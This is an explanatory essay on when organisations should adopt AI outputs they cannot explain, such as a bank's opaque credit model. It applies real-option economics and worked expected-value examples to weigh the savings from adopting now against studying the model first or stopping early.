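# Adopting AI outputs that nobody can explain: when savings outweigh understanding

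## What does it mean to adopt an AI output without understanding it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) often produces results that work before anyone can explain why, and an organisation with such a result must decide whether to use it yet. A bank that makes personal loans, for example, already has a model that estimates how likely each applicant is to default (stop repaying). Its data team has now used machine learning to train a new model, which predicted defaults more reliably than the old one when tested on several years of past loans. Nobody on the team can explain why the new model does better. Its calculation combines hundreds of facts about each applicant and is far too long to follow, and it occasionally gives a poor score to someone any loan officer would have considered safe.

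The bank can start using the new model next month and lose less on bad loans, or it can keep the old model, with its familiar mistakes, while it pays people to work out how the new one reaches its results. Much the same choice comes up with AI-generated software, trading rules and engineering designs. Delay costs money, but it may reveal a defect while it is still cheap to fix.

### The terms

An *opaque output* is an AI-produced model, program, decision or design that works by some measure, although its users cannot explain how. The bank's new model is one example. Opacity varies from person to person, so the company that built a model can understand it fairly well even if the bank that rents it does not.

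*Understanding* an output means knowing why it works well enough to predict when it will fail. If a bank knows that its model treats regular overtime pay as a sign of safety, it can expect errors when a recession ends overtime. An engineer who can describe every layer of a neural network but can't tell which borrowers it will misjudge doesn't understand its outputs in this sense, while a loan officer with a rough but correct account of the model's weak spots may come close. Understanding also comes in degrees. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent".

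*Validation* is checking, by tests, past data or proof, that an output performs as required. The bank validated its model by comparing the model's forecasts for old loans with what the borrowers did. It could do this without understanding how the model worked, which is why a careful organisation can consider an opaque output. But a test covers only the conditions in which it was run. If all the old loans date from years of low unemployment, a good score on them is little evidence of how the model would perform in a slump. A *hidden flaw* is a defect that the tests before adoption did not show.

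An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, such as a decision tree that sorts applicants with five yes-or-no questions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules, so a tree with thousands of branches is hardly interpretable, even though it has the same form.

A *post-hoc explanation* is a simplified account of an opaque model, made after the model is built. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have offered one at £45,000. This kind of explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Another common method, SHAP, assigns a share of the prediction to each input, such as income or credit history. A third, LIME, slightly alters one applicant's data, records how the opaque model's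 answers change, and fits a simple model to those answers.

All these methods describe a model's behaviour from outside, and their explanations may not match what the model computed. A tiny change in the data can produce a very different explanation, and there is no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is correct. Even a correct explanation can be narrow. The £45,000 figure is useful to the applicant, but the bank learns almost nothing from it about how the model will behave in a recession.

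(Usage varies, and readers of the literature should watch for it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model arrived at its output and "explainability" for why it gave that output. The American standards agency NIST has the two words the other way round.)

### Why nobody can explain it

Opacity has several sources, and they differ in what it would take to remove them.

One reason people may not understand an output is the model's complexity. In a linear regression, a relatively simple statistical model, each fact about an applicant has a fixed weight, so anyone can do the arithmetic and see what drove the result. A deep neural network passes the facts through many layers, with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, and the effect of each fact depends on the values of the others. Nobody can conclusively credit the result to particular inputs. Large language models,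 the systems behind chatbots, add an element of chance because they draw each next word at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get two different answers. More money and time can help people understand a complex model, but for some models the methods that would give a full explanation do not exist yet.

A firm may also not understand a model because the vendor keeps it secret. A bank that licenses a model may find that the supplier won't disclose how it works or what data went into it, even to an independent checker the bank hires. Building a replacement is seldom realistic for large language models, because financial firms generally have neither the money nor the computing power. The vendor may well have the missing knowledge, and a better contract could give the bank some of it, but not all. Disclosure also doesn't make a model less complex. Some developers publish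 the full set of numbers inside their language models, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that even those models' behavior remains hard to predict.

The last reason an output goes unexplained is that nobody has had the time or training to examine it. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and concluded that controls were not keeping pace with deployment. The survey covered 202 decision-makers at large American public companies, according to Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, a governance adviser's commentary on it. Among those whose companies were trying out or using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), 47% said that someone had bypassed the company's AI rules to meet a deadline. A deadline that leaves no time for a review will usually leave no time to explain the model either, though a skipped review and an unexplained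 model aren't quite the same thing. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and markets, found that a quarter of firms considered the shortage of skilled people a large constraint on their use of AI, and those are presumably the people who would have to explain its outputs.

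An organisation that says "we can't explain this model" may mean that no one can, that the supplier won't, or that the organisation hasn't tried. The cost of understanding the model differs greatly between these cases. If the organisation hasn't tried, it can cost a few weeks of someone's salary.

### How common the situation is

In the 2024 survey, 75% of the 118 firms that responded were already using AI. Among those using it or planning to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, and 34% reported a complete one. The Bank of England attributed this gap largely to models from outside suppliers. A third of all AI uses came from third parties, about twice the share in 2022. So the firms themselves pointed more to bought-in models, whose suppliers keep details secret, than to complexity.

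Firms rated their own understanding, and some may have overrated it. The most common type of model in the survey, at 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, which typically adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees. Few people could follow that calculation from end to end. A firm that claimed complete understanding of such a model probably meant that it knew the method and had seen a ranking of the inputs. Of the firms using AI, 81% applied some post-hoc explanation method, and over half applied three or more. Far fewer claimed complete understanding, which fits the distinction between having an explanation and understanding a model.

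Two years later, in October 2026, the Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), again a joint survey with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire, and that 86% of respondents were using AI. This time the survey gave separate figures for third-party and in-house systems. According to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had developed themselves, and 24% did so for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts.

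Third-party systems, the kind that firms know least about, made up 39% of the systems that firms reported. Among systems that firms rated "high materiality", meaning that a lot of money or many customers depend on them, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

The two regulators warned that direct comparison with 2024 is limited because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. High-materiality systems had also fallen from 16% to about 7% of the total, although their number had grown. Firms tightly limit the autonomy of most of their AI. Of those answering the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents that could act with broad autonomy. However, DIGIT reports that only around half of these firms monitored their systems continuously or reviewed them periodically. These findings cover one country's financial sector, where supervisors routinely ask about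 explanations, so it would be surprising if less regulated industries understood their AI better.

### What waiting costs and what it may buy

The most obvious cost of waiting is the savings forgone. Every month that the bank keeps its old model, it lends to some people whom the new one would have turned down, and rejects some who would have repaid. The old model's flaws cost the bank money even though they are familiar. The study itself takes analysts, computing time and perhaps an outside reviewer, and it may end without an answer. Finally, the bank may lose good borrowers to a competitor that can identify them more accurately and offer them a lower rate, leaving the bank with riskier borrowers.

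The size of the forgone savings is less certain than sales material suggests. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. AI has improved so quickly that the past may be a poor guide, and firm-wide figures can hide a single application that saves a lot of money. Still, many organisations are weighing the risk of a hidden flaw against savings they have not yet seen. In finance, many organisations find it difficult even to measure the value of the AI they have deployed, according to the Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial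 services*, which describes a survey of 628 organisations worldwide.

By waiting, the bank may find a flaw before it does damage. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention that insurers' models might underprice a risk without anyone noticing until the losses reach the balance sheet, and that models might discriminate unlawfully without anyone detecting it. In EY's survey, 92% of the organisations that put AI deployments through a formal review found problems, and Neely adds that the reviews changed deployment decisions. That figure needs discounting because EY sells such reviews, companies may submit their most worrying projects, and a "problem" can be anything from a missing document to a disaster. It still suggests that reviews usually find something.

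A study can also be worth its cost when it finds no flaw. It may show where the model is reliable, so that the bank can use it for salaried borrowers and keep the old model for the self-employed. It may also show that a strange-looking result is right. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch regulators who have observed that AI sometimes gives unintuitive estimates of a bank's credit exposure that are better than those of traditional models. A bank that rejected every odd result would lose these better estimates.

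Understanding an AI output also lets an organization give reasons to the people affected. An applicant whom the bank refuses will want to know why, and in many places has some right to an answer. A bank that doesn't know the reason can offer only a post-hoc explanation, without knowing whether it is true.

Waiting is valuable only to the extent that what the bank learns might change its decision. Economists call the gain from deciding after the information arrives the "option value of waiting".

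### Expected value and external harm

Economists compare a likely saving with an unlikely disaster using *expected value*, the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an opaque system saves its owner 10 million a year for five years, until something newer replaces it, but has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cost 300 million once. The owner then has a 90% chance of gaining 50 million and a 10% chance of losing 250 million, which is the 300 million loss minus the 50 million saved. The expected value of adopting the system at once is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 250, or 20 million.

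That 20 million is an average over many owners who make the same choice, most of whom do well while a few do very badly. If a loss of 250 million would bankrupt an owner, that owner has good reason to look beyond the average. The 10% chance of a flaw is also a guess, and it is hard to improve because the output is opaque. The guess matters because adoption loses money on average if the chance of a flaw is above one in six.

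The owner can instead commission a study, which takes a year, costs 1 million and has an 80% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. The owner also gives up 10 million in savings during that year, so the total cost is 11 million.

So far the sum treats the whole 300 million as the owner's loss. Often it isn't. *External harm* is the part of a loss that falls on people other than the adopter: borrowers who took on debts that a sound model would have refused them, say, or creditworthy families who could not get a mortgage. Imagine that 200 million of the 300 million falls on such people and 100 million on the bank. By its own accounts the bank now expects to gain 40 million from adopting at once, though the gain to everyone together is still 20 million. If the chance of a flaw is 20% instead of 10%, the bank still expects to come out 30 million ahead, while bank and borrowers together expect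 to lose 10 million. (Benefits can spill over as well, for instance when a better model makes loans cheaper, and a full account would include them.)

The harm can spread beyond a firm's own customers when many firms buy from the same supplier. In the 2024 survey, the three most-used model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Wraight reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has warned that one failure at a provider with thousands of client firms can affect the whole financial system. A bank deciding whether to adopt such a supplier's model for its own use has no particular reason to consider the harm a flaw in it would cause at other banks.

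## When is it worth paying to wait?

Adopting the opaque system at once has an expected value of 20 million. Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest whenever the expected benefits, in today's money, are at least as large as the cost, and by that rule the owner should go ahead. Pindyck's survey of the economics of investment, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), argues that this rule is wrong for any investment that a firm can postpone but can't undo. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to learn more before deciding, and the value of that chance is one of the costs of investing.

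Economists use the term *real option* for the right, but not the duty, to invest later, when more is known. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder buys if the share rises above that price and otherwise does nothing. Similarly, an organisation with an untried AI model can put it into use this year or next, or drop it.

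### Forests and widgets

The idea came partly from conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, started from the complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated uncertain harm as certain, and Claude Henry published on the same problem that year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains their reasoning with a forest that its owner can keep or irreversibly clear for farmland. The owner knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain valuable genetic material. In the chapter's example, keeping the forest for good brings 320 if the material turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while keeping it for now and clearing it later brings 140. An owner who waits to find out, rather than committing today to keeping the forest, can therefore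 still get 320 if the material is valuable, but gets 140 instead of 60 if it isn't.

Waiting helps here because the forest's value is uncertain, clearing it is irreversible, and people will learn its value later. The OECD points out that there is nothing to gain from delay if nobody will ever find out what the forest contains.

Pindyck gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up is worth $386 in today's money, even though the firm loses the first year's sale and has an even chance of never building. The difference, $86, is the option value of waiting. If the factory cost less than $642, the first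 year's revenue would be worth more than the chance to back out, and the firm should build at once.

(Environmental economists speak of "quasi-option value" and writers on finance of "real option value". Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, compares the two, which are closely related but not the same number.)

### Only bad news matters

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, compared the cost of delaying an investment with the probability that news will soon reveal it to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. A firm should invest at once only if the cost of delay is larger.

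This rule leaves out good news, and the widget factory shows why. Suppose the higher of next year's two possible prices is $200 instead of $150. Building now and waiting both become worth $250 more, because the firm would own a factory in the good case either way, so the advantage of waiting stays at $86. If instead the lower price is $25 rather than $50, the advantage grows to $211. Economists call this the "bad news principle", which Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, traces to Bernanke (1983), the journal version of the paper. The hope of good news is therefore no reason for the owner of an opaque output to delay adopting it. The owner should ask what a study could reveal that would make the owner regret having adopted the output.

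Bernanke also looked at when investors would stop investing. In his example, a country that imports energy faces a new cartel of exporters that may not last. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy and pay very well if the cartel collapses, or machines that save energy and pay moderately whatever happens. Both kinds earn more than idle money, yet investors may build neither for a time. At first they doubt that the cartel will survive and keep building the energy-hungry machines. When its future becomes hard to predict, they stop. Once it looks permanent, they put all their savings into the energy-saving machines. Waiting is therefore most valuable when the outcome is uncertain and investors expect to learn more soon. Bernanke notes that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon.

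### The investment threshold

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, begin with a canal through the Everglades, the Florida wetland. A government can postpone the canal, but once it has built it, it can't restore the ecology. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, and the paper works out how large the margin should be. In the notation that Pindyck uses, a firm should invest once the value of the project reaches

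V* = β/(β − 1) · I

Here V is what the project would be worth if the firm undertook it today, I is the cost that the firm could not recover afterwards, and V* is the lowest V at which investing beats waiting. The number β is always greater than one. It depends on the interest rate on a safe investment, r; on the volatility of the project's value, σ, which is roughly how far V moves in a typical year, in per cent; and on the yearly cost of delay as a share of V, written δ:

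β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, β is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. At a volatility of 10% the threshold is about 1.4 times the cost, and at 30% it is nearly 2.8 times. These are ordinary levels of risk, since McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the whole stock market at about 20%. In the journal version (1986), McDonald and Siegel again find that it can be right to wait until benefits are twice the cost, this time for investors who dislike risk but hold many different assets. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit set out the method at book length in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

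Tewari (2026) proves in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* that V* rises with uncertainty because a higher σ pulls β down towards one, which increases β/(β − 1). The economic reason is that a firm that has not yet invested can walk away if V collapses, so a large fall hurts it no more than a small one, while it benefits in full from a large rise. A firm that has already invested is fully exposed to both. This is consistent with Bernanke even though good news plays a role, because a firm that invests at once also gets the rises, and waiting adds protection against the falls. Even a firm that had no fear of risk and cared only about averages would wait.

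A higher cost of delay lowers the threshold. With volatility at 20%, raising δ from 4% to 8% reduces V* from twice the cost to about 1.4 times. The risk that the opportunity will vanish has a similar effect. McDonald and Siegel consider a project whose value may suddenly drop to zero, for instance because another firm has brought out something better. They show that the yearly chance of this acts like an addition to the firm's discount rate. For a project with no expected growth, a 10% yearly chance of collapse lowers the threshold from twice the cost to about 1.5 times. AI models go out of date quickly, so their owners should usually demand a smaller margin than the owners of a mine.

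The formula doesn't suit hidden flaws well, though. It assumes that the firm always knows what the project is worth today and is unsure only about the future, and that news arrives by itself, as it does when prices move. The owner of an opaque model doesn't know what the model is worth today and will learn little by waiting unless somebody studies it.

Recent papers on AI mostly deal with kinds of uncertainty other than hidden flaws. Tewari's model is about how good AI will be next year. Faster progress can be a reason to delay full deployment in this model, because a system installed today may capture little of the later improvement. In one example, deploying at once loses a little if the system captures 20% of the improvement and is clearly profitable if it captures 80%. (Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and chose the numbers for illustration.) Liu's *Integrating Generative Artificial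 Intelligence and Humans in Management under Uncertainty* comes closer to the problem of a hidden flaw. It models a firm considering a generative AI system that performs well with some probability and badly otherwise. The firm adopts sooner if good performance is more likely, and later if the market is more volatile. But the firm earns the average of the good and bad results and has no chance to find out which it will get, so it can't gain anything by studying the system first.

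### An opaque system, line by line

For a flaw that a study might find, it is more useful to list the possible outcomes. For the owner who adopts at once, the 20 million is five years' savings less a 10% chance of the 300 million loss:

50 − 0.1 × 300 = 50 − 30 = 20

The owner who studies first pays 1 million and has four years of savings left, or 40 million. With a 10% chance of a flaw and an 80% chance of finding it, the owner drops the system in 8% of cases and adopts it in the other 92%. The 92% includes the 2% in which the flaw exists and the study has missed it:

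−1 + 0.92 × 40 − 0.02 × 300 = −1 + 36.8 − 6 = 29.8

| What happens | Chance | Adopt at once (millions) | Study first (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no flaw | 90% | +50 | +39 |
| There is a flaw and the study finds it | 8% | −250 | −1 |
| There is a flaw and the study misses it | 2% | −250 | −261 |
| Expected value | | 20 | 29.8 |

Studying first is worth 9.8 million more than adopting at once. Adopting at once would still be better than never adopting, so it is a good investment by the business-school rule, but it is premature.

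Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. Delay costs 11 million. There is an 8% chance that the study will reveal adoption to be a mistake, in which case waiting saves the owner 260 million, the 300 million loss avoided minus the 40 million the system would still have saved. The expected saving from waiting is therefore 8% of 260 million, or 20.8 million, which exceeds the cost of delay by 9.8 million.

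The table also suggests why organisations may find studies hard to defend. In 92 cases out of 100, the owner who studied first ends up 11 million worse off than if it had adopted at once. The whole gain comes from the other eight cases, in which the study saves 249 million. A manager who orders such studies will usually have nothing to show for them except a delay. (A clean result does have some value as reassurance, since it lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2%.)

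Waiting costs 11 million, of which 10 million is lost savings, so the study's speed matters more to the owner than its price. A study that cost twice as much but took six months would raise the value of studying first from 29.8 to 33.4 million. Studying first would also be worth more if the owner could repair a flaw instead of dropping the system, reaching 33 million if repairs were free and instant.

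### Where the answer flips

All these figures are estimates, so the table shows how wrong each one can be before adopting at once becomes the better choice. It varies one figure at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Figure | In the example | Adopting at once is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly savings | 10 million | above about 17.4 million |
| Share of flaws the study finds | 80% | below about 42% |
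| Length of the study | 1 year | longer than about 2 years |
| Loss from a flaw | 300 million | below 177.5 million |
| Chance of a flaw | 10% | below about 5.3% |
| Price of the study | 1 million | above 10.8 million |

To derive the first of these figures, suppose the system saves one million more a year. This adds 5 million to the value of adopting at once but only 3.68 million to the value of studying first, because the owner then has four years of savings instead of five and a 92% chance of adopting. Studying first's lead of 9.8 million shrinks by 1.32 million for each extra million of yearly savings, and disappears when yearly savings reach about 17.4 million. The same method gives the other figures. For example, each further year of study costs 9.2 million in expected savings, so the lead covers only about one more year.

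The break-even loss of 177.5 million matters in practice because organisations can often influence the loss. A bank that could switch the model off quickly enough to keep the damage below that figure would do better to adopt it immediately and monitor it. A bank that bore only 100 million of the loss, while its customers bore the rest, would also do better to adopt immediately, counting only its own losses.

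The second break-even point is at about a 42% chance of a flaw. Above that, even studying first loses money on average, so the owner should drop the system without spending anything on it. A study is worth its cost only between the two break-even points, where the owner isn't fairly sure either way whether the system is sound. Bernanke's investors likewise stopped building until the cartel's future was clearer.

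Changing one figure at a time can make the conclusion look safer than it is. If the system saves 15 million a year and the study finds 60% of flaws, neither figure reaches its break-even point. Together they reverse the conclusion, because adopting at once is then worth 45 million and studying first is worth 43.4 million.

### When the figures are guesses

A rough guess at the chance of a flaw is good enough if it falls well inside the range from 5% to 42%. An owner who believes 10% when the truth is 20% still makes the right choice. Near 5%, the guess has to be more precise, but few organisations have adopted enough similar systems to tell a 3% chance from an 8% chance. A manager who wants to adopt can therefore pick the lower number with little risk of being contradicted. The OECD suggests that when the probabilities themselves are unknown, waiting may still be useful because it can bring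 better information about them. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much the owner should pay to wait.

The study's 80% success rate is just as uncertain. An owner could test the reviewers by planting known flaws in a copy of the model and counting how many they find, although real flaws may be harder to spot. The example also assumes that the reviewers never condemn a sound system. If they condemned more than about 27% of sound systems, and the owner dropped every system they condemned, adopting at once would be better. False alarms are a real risk with opaque outputs, because a reviewer who can't follow a calculation may mistake something unfamiliar for something wrong.

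The size of the savings may matter more than any of the probabilities. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the option value of waiting was real but much less important than getting the ordinary values right, such as the forest's benefits to people elsewhere. Evidence on the size of the option value is thin and varied, however. In a survey about water quality at a lake in Iowa, the compensation that 158 people wanted for giving up the chance to learn first was more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvements. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect of AI on productivity, so an owner might well find that the expected savings of 10 million a year are really 5 million. In that case adopting at once loses 5 million on average, while studying first is still worth 11.4 million. A year of measuring what the system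 would save could then be as useful as a year of looking for flaws.

Irreversibility is also harder to define than the theory suggests. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that the idea is poorly defined, because time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on whether the effects would fade on their own and whether anyone could undo them. In the running example, the owner can easily remove the system but can't take back the 300 million loss. Waiting can do lasting harm too. The OECD's example is climate change, where a government that postpones action to avoid wasting money may allow warming that it can't reverse. A bank that keeps its old model for another year will turn away some sound borrowers,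 and some of them will have lost the house they wanted to buy by the time it switches.

The study may also never produce an explanation. Suppose it has only some chance of working, and finds 80% of flaws if it does. The owner should then begin only if that chance is better than about 53%, because below this the study finds fewer than 42% of flaws overall. Deciding when to give up is harder. After a year with no answer either way, adopting is worth 10 million, while a second year of study would be worth 20.6 million if it still had an 80% chance of finding a flaw. After two such years, adopting is worth nothing, and a third year of study would be worth 11.4 million on the same assumption. An owner who never lowers the 80% will therefore keep studying until the system is nearly obsolete. But a failed year is evidence that the method doesn't work, and a second year isn't worthwhile if the owner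 thinks it would find fewer than about 41% of flaws.

Finally, waiting is worth nothing if the findings could not change the decision. If a flaw would cost only 30 million, the owner would adopt even after finding it, because the remaining savings are worth 40 million. If the chance of a flaw is 60% before the study, it is still about 23% after a clean result, which is too high to adopt. In both cases the owner can save the price of the study. Often an organisation's earlier commitments make the findings useless. A bank that has already signed a five-year licence and dismissed the people who ran the old model may learn a lot from a study but be unable to act on it.

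## Does using a system teach more than studying it?

So far, the owner of the opaque system could find a flaw only by studying the system for a year before anyone used it. This is *learning by study*, which means finding flaws through analysis or testing, without putting the output into use. In *learning by deployment*, flaws are found only because somebody is using the system. Two economics papers on AI differ on which kind of learning they assume is possible, and they reach opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt AI.

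The same split appeared in economics long before generative AI. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, studied projects such as nuclear power plants, whose builders don't know the final cost in advance. Part of the uncertainty comes from the prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not anyone is building. This price uncertainty is a reason to wait, just as the uncertain price of widgets was.

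The rest of the uncertainty is about how difficult the job is, and builders learn that only by doing it, however long they wait. Suppose a project pays $2.80 and its first phase costs $1. There is an even chance that the first phase will complete the project and an even chance that a second phase, costing another $4, will be needed. A firm that commits to finishing either way spends $3 on average and so loses 20 cents. A firm that spends the first dollar and quits if a second phase is needed makes 40 cents on average.

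A hidden flaw is more like the difficulty of a construction job than the price of materials, because nobody will discover it while the system sits unused. Pindyck adds in a footnote that an engineering study can sometimes reduce the uncertainty before construction starts. The firm must then choose between building now, studying first and giving up. The owner of an opaque system faces the same choice.

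### If time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider when each sector of an economy should switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster, but some of its uses may turn out to be disastrous, leading to disinformation, mass unemployment or cyberattacks, for example. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

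With h for the harm (the paper uses another letter), a sector should switch when

αN − O > μλη · [ O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − α)N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is what the sector gains each year by switching. N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector.

The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. The probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster is μ, and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming, so μλ is roughly the chance of one this year. The chance that the sector then can't go back is η. The brackets contain a stuck sector's net loss, which is the old technology's output, gone for good, plus the harm, h, minus what the new technology still produces. Dividing by ρ − g, where ρ is the discount rate, turns a yearly amount growing at rate g into a lump sum in today's money.

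Adoption should be gradual because each year without a disaster lowers μ, which shrinks the right side. Sectors that could do little harm switch first, and the more dangerous ones follow once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If every sector switched immediately and a disaster followed, many would be unable to switch back.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of a disaster. If it happens, it arrives after 20 years on average and leaves half of the sectors that switched to the new technology unable to go back. The harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one has fallen to about 8%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one everywhere. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, it should take almost 60.

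There are two reasons to adopt a better technology more slowly. The harm it can do grows with its capabilities, and faster growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of the total. In the formula, ρ is 4%, so the faster growth cuts ρ − g_N from 1.4% to 0.2% and makes the same excess harm count seven times as much. A sector that could do harm worth twice its output should switch after about 29 years in the slow case and about 37 in the fast one. The effect reverses when the harm is smaller than the sector's output. Such a sector would eventually be better off with the new technology even after a disaster, and faster growth is then a reason to adopt sooner.

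The decades in this example aren't a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they chose several of the other figures for illustration. If a disaster took five years on average to arrive instead of 20, the slow case would take about 21 years, roughly half as long.

A more basic problem is the model's assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they accept that early adoption might help people learn. The assumption suits a single bank better than a whole economy, because one bank can wait and learn from what happens to the banks that adopt the technology, but no bank can learn this way if they all wait.

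### If only use reveals it

Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In each of the model's two periods, society chooses how much of the technology to adopt, from none to all. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, in which case full adoption also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of noticing the harm by the end of the first period equals the share adopted, so society has a 50% chance if it adopts half and no chance if it adopts nothing.

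Suppose the benefit b is 1, the damage d is 4, and a gain in the second period counts for 0.9 of the same gain in the first. If society could never learn anything, it should adopt the system as long as the expected damage is smaller than the benefit, which is true when the probability of harm is below 0.25.

Now suppose that it can learn by using the technology, and can also stop. At a probability of 0.3, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4). But society then knows whether the technology is harmful. If it is, society drops it. If it isn't, which has a 70% chance, society gains 1 in the second period, and this prospect is worth 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, today. The total is 0.43, so it is worth adopting the technology even though it loses money on average in the first period. Full adoption pays when

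b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0, which means μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

Here δ is 0.9, not the cost of delay it stood for earlier. The highest tolerable probability of harm is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 0.61. That must be an error, because under the draft's own payoffs, adopting when the probability of harm is 0.5 loses 0.55.

If society can't undo its adoption, whatever it adopts in the first period stays in use in the second. Full adoption is then right only up to a probability of about 0.15. Above that, society should adopt part of the technology, so that it has some chance of noticing harm while much of the economy is still free of it. The best share is about 69% at a probability of 0.2, and half at 0.25. Once the probability passes about 0.29, society should adopt nothing. (The draft puts this last limit at 0.33, but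 its payoffs don't support partial adoption that far.)

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by use, can stop | Learning by use, can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt in part |
| 0.25 to 0.29 | Don't adopt | Adopt fully | Adopt in part |
| 0.29 to 0.39 | Don't adopt | Adopt fully | Don't adopt |
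| Above 0.39 | Don't adopt | Don't adopt | Don't adopt |

Gans also considers "lab learning", where society can learn about the technology without using it. In his model, lab learning is a reason to delay if adoption is irreversible, as Acemoglu and Lensman found. But if society can stop using the technology, lab learning makes no difference to the first period, because people can use the technology and study it at the same time. The published article, Gans (2025), keeps the general conclusion that learning by doing favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

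The model assumes that a single period of full use reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, which favours early adopters. Few real systems can be judged so quickly or with such certainty. The model also doesn't estimate how much damage a particular organisation would suffer before it managed to stop.

### Stopping early and starting small

In the running example, adopting at once was worth 20 million and studying first 29.8 million, on the assumption that a flaw always costs the full 300 million. Suppose instead that a flaw shows itself during the first year of use, and that the owner can switch the system off after suffering 30% of the loss, or 90 million. Adopting at once is then worth

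0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (10 − 90) = 45 − 8 = 37

An owner who studies first can also stop early if the study has missed a flaw, so studying first becomes more valuable too:

−1 + 0.9 × 40 + 0.02 × (10 − 90) = −1 + 36 − 1.6 = 33.4

Adopting at once now comes out 3.6 million ahead. It stays ahead as long as the owner can stop before suffering 45% of the loss, or 135 million. (The earlier break-even point, 177.5 million, was higher because the flawed system went on saving money. An owner who switches it off loses those savings.)

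An owner who would otherwise suffer the whole loss could therefore spend up to 7.2 million on a way to stop in time and still do better than by studying first without one. For the bank, this would mainly mean keeping the old model running and retaining the people who know how to use it. Gans argues that whole technologies face a similar problem, because by the time a harm emerges, the dominant design may be so far ahead that there is no practical alternative. He suggests that governments fund alternatives before anyone needs them.

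An organisation that rents its model also depends on the supplier for information about it. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI companies that choose between cheap, reversible "patches" and expensive, harder-to-reverse "pivots", such as a new base model. In this theory, a company does best to stop publishing performance and safety results for a short, announced period just before a major release. If Buhai is right, customers will get the least news from the supplier just before a change that they may be unable to reverse. The change can also make their own experience out of date, since a year of using the old model may be little help in predicting where the new one fails.

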